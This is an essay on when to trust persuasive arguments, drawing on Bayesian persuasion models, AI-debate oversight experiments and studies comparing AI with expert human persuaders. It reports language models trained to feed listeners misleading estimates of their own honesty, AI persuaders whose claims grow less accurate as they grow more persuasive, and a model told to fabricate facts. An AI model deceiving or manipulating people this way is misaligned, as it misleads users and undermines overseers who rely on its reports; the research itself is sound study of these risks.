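Alexander limits his own helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most other things. But he thinks most people are right never to let anyone convince them of a belief that sounds weird. He says a politician, a crooked businessman or a smooth-talking lover could argue the average uneducated person into anything.

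This is a different policy, because it judges arguments by their conclusions. It has some practical appeal, since anyone can tell when a claim sounds weird, but it's hard to find out how a source chooses its arguments. It would have led readers to reject Velikovsky's claims, but it wouldn't protect them from a con man selling an ordinary-sounding investment.

What sounds weird also depends on where a person grew up. Alexander himself mentions that in some circles it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. A villager who rejected every weird idea would have gone on believing in witches, because it was weird to deny that they existed.

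A law student who commented on the essay at Slate Star Codex, Alexander's old blog, had been researching eugenics and *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the state to sterilize people against their will. The student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, a curmudgeonly Catholic who gave no reasons. The case suggests that whether it is wise to ignore an argument depends a great deal on what one relies on instead. If Butler's religion kept those arguments from persuading him, stubbornness worked well here. But someone who believed whatever prestigious people believed, as Alexander does about archaeology, would probably have sided with the majority.

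Alexander says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that an unorthodox historian is right. That doesn't follow from his own reasoning, which gives the historian's argument a likelihood ratio of 1 and so leaves the probability unchanged. If he gave the historian a 2% chance of being right before hearing the argument, he should still give him 2% afterwards. That hardly matters for a claim about the Bronze Age, but a 2% chance of lead in the tap water is plenty of reason to order a test.

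His later advice is more moderate. He writes that people who easily shrug off conspiracy theories are often so biased against them that they also reject true ones. If a theory seems convincing but has the usual marks of a conspiracy theory, he suggests noting both facts and living with the discomfort for a while. He did this with his own worries about Atlantis and eventually settled them without embarrassing himself. A reader who does the same keeps her belief for now but remembers the argument, so she can recognize a later discovery that supports it.

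Doctors have a better version of the policy. By the estimates Alexander mentions, between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong, and many wrong ones sound convincing to anyone outside the subspecialty. So doctors wait until other researchers have repeated a study and reviewers have assessed all the results together. A long wait harms patients if the treatment works. But unlike "reject what sounds weird", their version specifies what evidence would be enough. Doctors can also apply it to studies that support what they already prescribe, though they may be tempted not to.

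### Fake diamonds

Alexander gives up on arguments only in a few notorious fields. The philosopher Ari Deller argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that AI could make persuasive arguments untrustworthy much more generally. Deller expects people to form more and more of their beliefs from AI-generated arguments, so the problem would affect a very wide range of beliefs.

McKenna (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the paper. Developers can easily train an AI to be persuasive, because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Training it to be truthful is harder, because the people who grade its answers to difficult questions often don't know which are true. So AI will probably become extremely persuasive without becoming reliably truthful. An expert commenting on recent persuasion studies for Science Media Centre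 Spain already saw signs of this, because the techniques that made AI most persuasive also made it less accurate.

Such systems will produce persuasive arguments for all sorts of conclusions, many of them false. Eventually a large share of persuasive arguments will be bad, and an argument's persuasiveness will no longer indicate that it is good. That gives people an undercutting defeater for beliefs they form from AI-generated arguments. Deller thinks such a belief isn't knowledge even when it happens to be true.

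Deller's conclusion goes beyond the old sceptical point that any argument might be mistaken, because it requires bad arguments to be common. He explains why with an analogy to diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. In the 1990s, manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a synthetic stone that passes the same test. Suppose a jeweller tests 1,000 diamonds and 10 pieces of moissanite, and all of them pass. A stone that passes is 99% likely to be a diamond. With 1,000 pieces of moissanite instead of 10, the chance is only 50%, even though the test is the same.

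*Synthetic Moissanite* (Nassau, McClure and colleagues, 1997) confirmed that the thermal probes then on sale identified the new stone as diamond, but found that gemologists could readily tell the two apart in other ways. Likewise, a persuasive argument that the tap water is unsafe may prove little, but a laboratory can still test the water. Deller's argument is most worrying for questions in ethics and politics, where people have few ways to check a conclusion except by considering more arguments.

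The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* is more hopeful. It accepts that AI has broken the link between good writing and good thinking, but argues that if AI can make everyone's case sound convincing, readers who are open to persuasion will have to compare the arguments themselves. That would be an improvement if they could do it well. The students who talked to an AI about physics mostly couldn't, even though the questions they were answering had definite right answers.

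Deller's argument doesn't support keeping a prior that came from an equally suspect source. Suppose the woman with the tap water was once undecided, and her 95% confidence rests entirely on one persuasive article, which moved her odds from even to 19 to 1. She then reads a persuasive argument for the other side and thinks there is a 50% chance that it came from a manipulator. If she discounts only the new argument, she stays 91% sure. But if the article is equally likely to have come from a manipulator, it should have moved her odds only to 1.9 to 1. If she discounts both, she ends up at 51%.

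She can escape this if she has a reason to trust the article more. A ring that passed the thermal test in 1985 is still almost certainly a diamond, because there was hardly any moissanite on the market then. Similarly, a belief that someone formed by reading arguments before AI could write them may deserve more confidence than an equally persuasive argument that turns up today. This is a respectable reason to favour some old beliefs over new arguments, but it depends on how and when a person formed them, so it doesn't help with beliefs she formed last month. Alexander's reading also shows that people wrote plenty of convincing nonsense before AI.

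Deller argues that people's natural vigilance will either fail to stop them from finding AI's arguments persuasive or make them so wary that they reject good arguments along with bad ones.

### Too many arguments

McKenna agrees that AI-generated arguments can undermine knowledge, but thinks their number matters more than how persuasive each one is. Moissanite caused trouble because there was so much of it, and it only had to be good enough to pass for diamond. AI can produce far more decent arguments than anyone could examine, on every side of every question, at almost no cost. Someone who looks for a persuasive argument against one of their beliefs will then find one whether or not the belief is wrong, so finding one is very little evidence against the belief.

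McKenna also thinks it is risky to rest the case on a future super-persuasive AI, since there may be limits to how persuadable people are. That reason was already weak when the commentary appeared, because Hackenburg and colleagues had reported that AI is more persuasive than even expert humans. But the argument from quantity doesn't depend on that reason.

Human intellectuals argue persuasively for conclusions that can't all be true, so many of their arguments must be bad too. McKenna suggests that if this doesn't undermine everything people learn from them, it is because people take a long time to produce good-sounding arguments. Yet a handful of writers were enough to leave Alexander unable to tell which arguments about ancient history were right. How many bad arguments it takes to do this seems to depend on the subject and on how much the reader knows.

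An earlier paper, McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?*, argues that it isn't irrational to let an AI persuade you. Suppose a chatbot gives someone many good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, and after thinking them over she becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. McKenna sees this as an ordinary response to new evidence. AI makes mistakes, but so do people, and people also lie. Someone who refuses to learn from AI will usually have to learn from other people, and a well-informed and trustworthy friend isn't always available.

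That is reasonable, but McKenna deliberately sets aside operators who act in bad faith, and a listener usually can't ignore that possibility. McKenna also compares AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for whatever they liked. If a chatbot would have argued just as well for higher taxes, its persuasive case for lower taxes is weak evidence that they are better. Any facts it mentioned still count if the listener can check them, though she should wonder which facts it left out.

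McKenna worries most about who will supply the arguments. Public debate works best when people hear a fair sample of the arguments on each side. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest AI models, and they could flood the debate with arguments for whatever they favour, perhaps sincerely. A reader could then weigh every argument she met fairly and still go wrong, because she had met a lopsided set. Ignoring arguments that contradict her beliefs wouldn't help if the companies favoured what she already believed.

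## The prosecutor and the judge: evidence chosen by a persuader

A company that decides which questions to investigate can mislead people without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can gain this way from a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants. The gain can be large, but it has a limit, which is lower when the listener has a strong, accurate prior against the claim.

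### Sixty convictions out of a hundred

Their main example is a trial. A judge thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if her confidence in guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

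If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from a less accurate investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor's investigation incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. An incriminating report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the odds of guilt from 3:7 to even, just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

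The judge is right about 70 of the 100, namely the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right about 70 if she had ignored the reports and acquitted everyone. This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never makes a rational listener worse off on average. The evidence doesn't make her better off either, because the prosecutor has arranged it so that he gets all the benefit.

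A judge who discounts everything this prosecutor says therefore loses nothing. But if an honest prosecutor replaces him and orders the investigation that always finds the truth, a judge who listens will be right every time, while one who ignores the new prosecutor will still be right only 70% of the time.

### The most a persuader can win

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, however clever he is. Suppose a listener gives the persuader's claim a prior of *p* and accepts it if her confidence reaches a threshold *t*. Suppose also that she is calibrated, meaning that claims she is 50% sure of turn out true half the time, and so on. If she accepts the claim in a share *A* of all cases, it must be true in at least *t* × *A* of all cases, since at least a share *t* of her acceptances are correct. But the claim is true in only *p* of all cases. So

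*t* × *A* ≤ *p*, and therefore *A* ≤ *p* / *t*.

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If her prior had been 10%, the prosecutor could have won a conviction at most 20% of the time. Likewise, a woman who is 95% sure her tap water is safe, and who would buy a filter if she became 50% sure it wasn't, will buy one at most 10% of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor does at least as well as a persuader could under any other rules of communication. Being able to lie or hide results wouldn't help him, because a rational listener who understands the situation would allow for it.

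The threshold for acting matters as much as the prior. Someone who starts out 1% sure that sending her savings to a stranger is a good idea, and who would need to be 99% sure to do it, will do it at most about 1% of the time. But if a cheap lead test is worth ordering at a 2% risk of lead, a woman who already puts the risk at 5% will order one without being persuaded.

So a strong prior protects people without any discounting. The judge gives every report its full likelihood ratio, but the persuader needs stronger evidence to convince her. The prior has to be accurate for the cases this persuader brings, though. If the judge takes her 30% prior of guilt from national figures, and fewer than 30% of the people this prosecutor charges are guilty, she will convict too many innocent people.

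### A judge who is hard to convince

The model also contains an argument for discounting. Suppose the judge announces beforehand that she will halve the likelihood ratio of every incriminating report. The prosecutor's old investigation no longer works, because she will treat its likelihood ratio of 7/3 as 7/6 and end up only 33% sure of guilt. To get any convictions, he has to produce better evidence, from an investigation that incriminates three in fourteen innocent people instead of three in seven. She then convicts 45 of the 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and reaches the correct verdict in 85 cases.

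This works only if the prosecutor knows her policy and can improve his evidence. Suppose the only available test incriminates 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who takes it at face value will be right 80% of the time. If she halves the ratio, no report will convince her, and she will be right 70% of the time. A listener who privately resolves to be stubborn doesn't give anyone a reason to bring her better evidence, and if she resolves to ignore evidence altogether, persuaders have no reason to provide it.

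### A judge who is wrong about the prosecutor

The judge's safety depends on knowing which investigation the prosecutor chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to some institutions that make this realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling their first patient. But a person talking to a chatbot seldom knows what it looked for or left out.

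Suppose the prosecutor incriminates everyone. If the judge knows this, his reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she acquits everyone. But if she thinks he always finds the truth, she convicts all 100 defendants and is right about only 30.

| What the prosecutor does | What the judge thinks he does | Right if she listens | Right if she ignores him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the truth | Finds the truth | 100 | 70 |
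| Incriminates the guilty and 3 in 7 of the innocent | Exactly that | 70 | 70 |
| Incriminates everyone | Incriminates everyone | 70 | 70 |
| Incriminates everyone | Finds the truth | 30 | 70 |

If the judge ignores the prosecutor, she always gets 70% of verdicts right, because she relies only on her prior. Suppose she is unsure whether he is honest and reports the truth, or is a manipulator who incriminates everyone. She should then convict on an incriminating report if she thinks there is at least a 57% chance that he is honest. If she overestimates that chance, she will convict many innocent people.

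A rational listener who suspects tampering gives less weight to reports that suit the tamperer, whether or not she already agrees with them. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest, without knowing whether the country's leader dictated it. Suppose a genuine report is favourable 75% of the time in good conditions and 25% of the time in bad ones, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If there is a 50% chance that a leader who always wants good news dictated the report, the ratio is only 1.4. An unfavourable report keeps its full weight, because such a leader would never have dictated it.

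A persuader may also try to supply the listener's estimate of the persuader's honesty. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models taught to do this in ordinary conversation. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying about it. The persuader picks such figures to make the buyer accept, though they sound candid. In one setting, a persuader built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98% of the time with this method and 58% with a simpler approach.

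The listeners in that comparison were other AI models, so people may be harder to fool. But the seller doesn't have to keep to the 80%. If he praises every bad car, a buyer who calculates correctly from his 80% figure will trust him too much, and the ceiling of *p*/*t* won't protect her.

### Interpreting what everyone already knows

Persuaders often offer no new evidence and only interpret facts the listener already has. For example, an estate agent says that house prices in the neighbourhood are high because of the schools, or campaign staff tell journalists after a televised debate what the candidates' performances meant. *Using Models to Persuade* (2019) studies this kind of persuasion. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can't easily come up with interpretations themselves and adopt whichever one makes the known facts most probable, given their priors.

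For example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that the entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same all along, and starts out considering every possible chance equally likely. She should then give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. But someone who wants her money tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she believes this, her estimate rises to 80%.

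She has some reason to believe the new story, even though it is false in the example. This exact sequence of failures and successes had an 8.3% chance of occurring if the entrepreneur's ability changed after the second company, about five times the 1.7% chance if nothing changed.

The story fits so well partly because the persuader chose it after seeing the results. He could have put the change after any of the first four companies, and he picked the place that fit the results best. If the investor considers all four places equally likely, the idea that something changed fits only about 2.3 times as well as the idea that nothing did. She can make this correction without discounting the story because of its conclusion, and she should apply it just as readily to a story from someone who wants to talk her out of investing.

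A prior offers some protection here too. Pat, an investor in another of their examples, thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and will invest in one if he becomes at least 50% sure that it is. He also thinks that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, so he expects 35% of all funds to have had them. Seeing that a fund had high returns makes him 43% sure that it is good, which isn't enough for him to invest.

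A broker now tells him that every good fund had high returns and that about 19% of bad ones did too. This fits the facts as well as his own view does, and it makes him 57% sure that the fund is good, so he invests. She couldn't tell him that only good funds have high returns, because that would make high returns rarer (20%) than Pat already thinks, and her story would fit the facts worse than his.

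More generally, the highest confidence an interpretation can give him is

his prior in the claim / the probability he gave the facts beforehand.

This is because no interpretation can make the facts more than 100% likely if the claim is true, and the interpretation has to fit them at least as well as his own does. For Pat the limit is 20/35, or 57%. If he had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 10/30, or 33%, and no story about last year's returns could have made him invest.

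Unlike *p*/*t*, this limit disappears when the facts are surprising. Suppose the fund had *very* high returns, which Pat expected of only 7% of funds. Since 7% is less than his prior of 20%, the broker could make him certain that the fund is good. Likewise, the limit doesn't protect a woman who gives her tap water a 5% chance of being unsafe if an AI points to a run of test results she would have thought 2% likely. Any long, detailed record is improbable in this sense, so a persuader who can interpret one freely can change beliefs a great deal. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader who may offer any interpretation can raise the investor's estimate to 99%.

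One remedy is to wait for facts that the persuader hadn't seen. In *Good to Great* (2001), the management writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and explained what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the returns up to then were eight times as likely under his explanation, that the companies had really changed, as under luck. But over nearly two decades after the book came out, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included, luck fits the returns better than his explanation does.

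Schwartzstein and Sunderam warn that demanding a closer fit to the facts from biased persuaders may backfire. The interpretations that fit best make the facts unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. So a listener who sets a higher standard learns less from all the facts, including those that should have changed her mind, and can still be misled.

### A second advocate

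If one persuader chooses the evidence, it might help to hear from another who wants the opposite verdict. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's investigation incriminates 30 innocent people. A defence lawyer who can order her own tests has a strong incentive to identify those people, and if her tests are good enough, the judge will be right about all 100 defendants.

Whether this works depends on what the advocates can prove and how much the listener knows. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that when advocates can hide facts but can't fake them, competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows what the advocates want. For example, if she knows that a filter company has tested the town's water and won't show her the results, she can infer that they were probably clean. An unsophisticated listener wouldn't notice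 that the results were missing. Adding competitors is not generally enough to help her unless their interests are so opposed that whatever one side hides, the other wants to reveal.

Rivals aren't always opposed in this way. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies, each with a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work well. If both companies revealed how well their own drugs worked, each would sell to 34% of patients. If neither did, each would sell to 25%. If only one did, it would sell to 20% and its rival to 40%. So each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and the patients learn nothing. If the companies merged, they would reveal how well both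 drugs worked.

The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition can't give people less information than collusion would, if each persuader alone could reveal as much as all of them together. Their proof assumes that no persuader can obscure the others' information with useless messages. An AI that can easily produce thousands of arguments might well do that to a human listener.

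Competition helps much less when the advocates can only interpret facts that everyone already has. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a juror who is open to any interpretation ends up with the verdict she would have given before the trial. Whenever one lawyer uses the evidence to move her away from her prior, the other can offer a story in which that evidence was to be expected, and that story fits better. With two opposed persuaders, the investor's estimate for the entrepreneur's sixth company returns to her starting point of 50%, although the record justified 57%.

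An honest advocate can lose for the same reason. If an advocate accurately explains that part of a record is noise, that interpretation fits the record imperfectly, and a rival can beat it with one that explains everything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that climate scientists face this problem when they admit that some temperature variation is random. An aligned adviser that won't overstate its case might face it too.

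A juror who hears two advocates tell skillful stories may do no better than one who ignores them both, but she can do much better if they bring facts she can check.

### AI debates before people with strong beliefs

In AI safety research, "debate" means that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which answer is right. Researchers hope debate will let people supervise AI that knows more than they do, because keeping up a consistent lie should be harder than exposing one.

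Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people who held firm opinions. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to act as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They first said whether the claim was true and how sure they were. Then they either watched two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, debate it for three rounds or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser. In both cases they could ask questions, and the AIs cited sources. The researchers assigned the single adviser a side, which was the true one about half the time.

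| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. The single adviser made the mainstream judges worse and helped the sceptics, though perhaps slightly less than debate did (the difference was not statistically significant).

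In the sessions with a single adviser, judges would have done better if they had ignored every contradiction. The adviser contradicted the judge's first answer in 223 sessions. The judge had been right in 140 of these, and the adviser talked the judge out of the right answer in 71. In the other 83, the judge had been wrong, and accepted the correction in 62. Accuracy across the 223 sessions fell from 63% to 59%.

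But that depends on how often the adviser was right. An adviser who contradicted a judge was right only 37% of the time, because the judges mostly started out right and the researchers chose the adviser's side at random. If judges always accepted about 75% of true contradictions and 51% of false ones, as they did here, they would be right more often by listening to the adviser than by ignoring it whenever more than about 40% of the contradictions were true. If 90% were true, judges who listened would be right 72% of the time when contradicted, compared with 10% for judges who ignored the adviser.

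The sceptics resisted false contradictions better than the mainstream judges did, without rejecting many more true ones. They gave up a right answer 39% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them, compared with 61% for the mainstream judges. They accepted 72% of the adviser's correct contradictions, compared with 78% for the mainstream judges.

Confidence was a cruder defence, because confident judges were harder to mislead but also harder to correct. With a single adviser, judges who had been at least 70% sure gave up 27% of their right answers and 42% of their wrong ones, while judges who had been less than 40% sure gave up 41% and 54%. In debates, the confident judges gave up only 13% of their right answers, but also only 33% of their wrong ones.

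*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments with 507 people and a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three short turns.

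Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser with an assigned side barely changed it (51% before, 49% after). Random guessing would have raised the debate group's accuracy to 50%, so 58% is a modest score for judges who had heard a very capable AI defend the truth. Still, they would have stayed at 41% if they had refused to change their minds. A group of judges who pooled their answers by weighted voting did better, going from 46% to 65%.

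Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim instead of the one they had seen debated. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that the judges had corrected their general beliefs. A listener also can't count on another AI to make the decision, because debate helped some AI judges and may have harmed others.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that making an AI defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen can make it an artificially poor adviser. Most people talk to chatbots that choose their own answers. The same paper notes that in some earlier experiments, debate did well when the AIs could show the judge passages from a text the judge hadn't seen. The gains were smaller in tasks such as mathematics and coding. This fits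 the economists' conclusion that a second advocate helps most by revealing evidence the first one left out.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions that an old version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. A listener who asks a mostly reliable chatbot to argue the other side may therefore catch some of its errors but reject about as many of its correct answers.

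In a second study, people researched the AI's answers online. They came away more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

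## AI against expert human persuaders

When an AI adviser wrongly contradicted people in the Covid-19 experiments, it talked them out of about half of their right answers. A skilled human might have done as well, but those experiments included none for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with one or the other. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters. Nobody asked the participants to discount anything, but many began by opposing the view they heard, so the results show how much protection an ordinary contrary opinion gives.

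### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI arguing for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Ratings drift a little when people answer the same question twice, and comparison with the control group removes that drift. So an effect of 8 points means people ended up 8 points more favourable than they would have been after a neutral chat.

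The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about. In every group except the random laypeople, the most persuasive person won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
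|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Among the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

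The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and wait as long before sending them. Without those limits, it produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Even with the limits, the AI was as persuasive as the debaters, so a listener shouldn't expect to be safe just because she asks a chatbot for short answers and takes her time over them.

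In the fourth experiment, after a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. Linch objects that donations this small may be a poor guide to larger ones. But the result makes it less likely that people were only saying that the AI had persuaded them. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

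### What initial opposition did

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of them would have switched anyway, since someone who rates a policy at 48 might rate it at 52 fifteen minutes later without being persuaded. But the researchers assigned partners at random, so these switches can't explain the difference between AI and humans.

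AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who agreed less to begin with. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement (where three quarters of participants agreed more) and 3.7 points at the 75th. At least part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because the scale stops at 100 and people who already agree have little room to move. Any remaining difference might mean that opponents are especially vulnerable to AI.

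Suppose an AI always moves a listener a fifth of the way from their starting score to 100, and a human moves them a tenth of the way. If the listener starts at 20, the AI gains 16 points and the human gains 8, so the AI leads by 8. If the listener starts at 80, the AI gains 4 and the human gains 2, so the AI leads by only 2, even though it is still twice as persuasive as the human.

AI's lead over human persuaders also doesn't measure how easy people are to persuade. If humans move one group by 15 points and AI moves it by 18, while humans move a second group by 1 point and AI moves it by 8, AI's lead is larger in the second group, even though that group is much harder to persuade. The same caution applies to AI's lead of 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The difference could mean that knowledge gives some protection against AI in particular,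 or that the human persuaders did relatively badly with people who knew little.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) is an earlier, larger study and a better guide to total persuasion. In it, 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. In the average condition, AI moved people by 9.4 points overall, and by 15.2 points if they had disagreed at first. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimates were 15.9 and 26.5 points.

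So people with contrary opinions moved further than average. The ceiling presumably contributed to this too, but that shouldn't reassure a listener who hopes her opposition will keep her from being persuaded, because she has room to move.

It is also roughly what one would expect from people who didn't discount much. Probability offers a useful comparison, although agreement with a policy isn't a probability, since it depends on values as well as facts. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a doubter from 20% to 33% and a believer from 80% to 89%, a gain of 13 percentage points for the doubter and 9 for the believer. If the doubter had cut the ratio to 1.2 because the argument contradicted her, she would have reached only 23%, a smaller gain than the believer's. The participants may have discounted a little, but not enough to make opponents harder to move than supporters.

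### More claims than anyone can check

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual listener added less than half a point.

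The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. It explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies.

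The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters seem to have made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed-down AI did with 12. Perhaps people make each claim more persuasive by choosing it better or by listening first.

AI's claims also became less accurate as it made more of them. Across the *Science* study, 81% of claims were accurate. When instructed to give facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were false. The average condition produced 5.6, of which 16%, or about one, were false.

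The false claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, though, whether listeners felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Checking claims is usually a listener's best protection against a persuader she can't trust, but an AI makes claims faster than she can check them. If it makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all takes nearly two hours. If she checks only three, and 30% of the AI's claims are wrong, there is about a one in three chance that she will find no errors.

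Even checking every claim wouldn't be enough. Suppose the woman who is 95% sure that her tap water is safe hears 22 independent claims that it isn't, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together they multiply the odds that the water is unsafe by about 55, and her confidence falls to 26%. If she checks them all and discards seven that are false, the other 15 still multiply the odds by about 15, which leaves her 55% confident. But the AI may have picked those 15 true claims out of hundreds, and it might have found 15 equally strong ones that the water is safe.

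Discounting each fact a little doesn't help much either. If she cuts every ratio from 1.2 to 1.1, 22 facts lower her confidence to 70%, and 37 facts lower it to 36%. A persuader who can easily keep adding facts will overcome any fixed discount, unless she ignores the facts completely.

She would do better to treat the whole conversation as a single piece of evidence. If the AI would have argued against the water whether or not it was safe, the conversation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many facts it contains. But if the AI was an honest adviser that had gathered all the relevant test results, the facts together give a likelihood ratio of 55, and if she ignores them, she will go on drinking water that is probably unsafe.

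### Few people choose to listen

The researchers in these experiments paid people to hold a conversation. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people outside a survey, with Meta ads that offered $1 to anyone who would talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the offer to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

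They estimated that winning a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in their surveys, and that the videos would be only 1% as effective. The median expert they consulted thought the videos would be 14% as effective, which would cut the cost of using videos to about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

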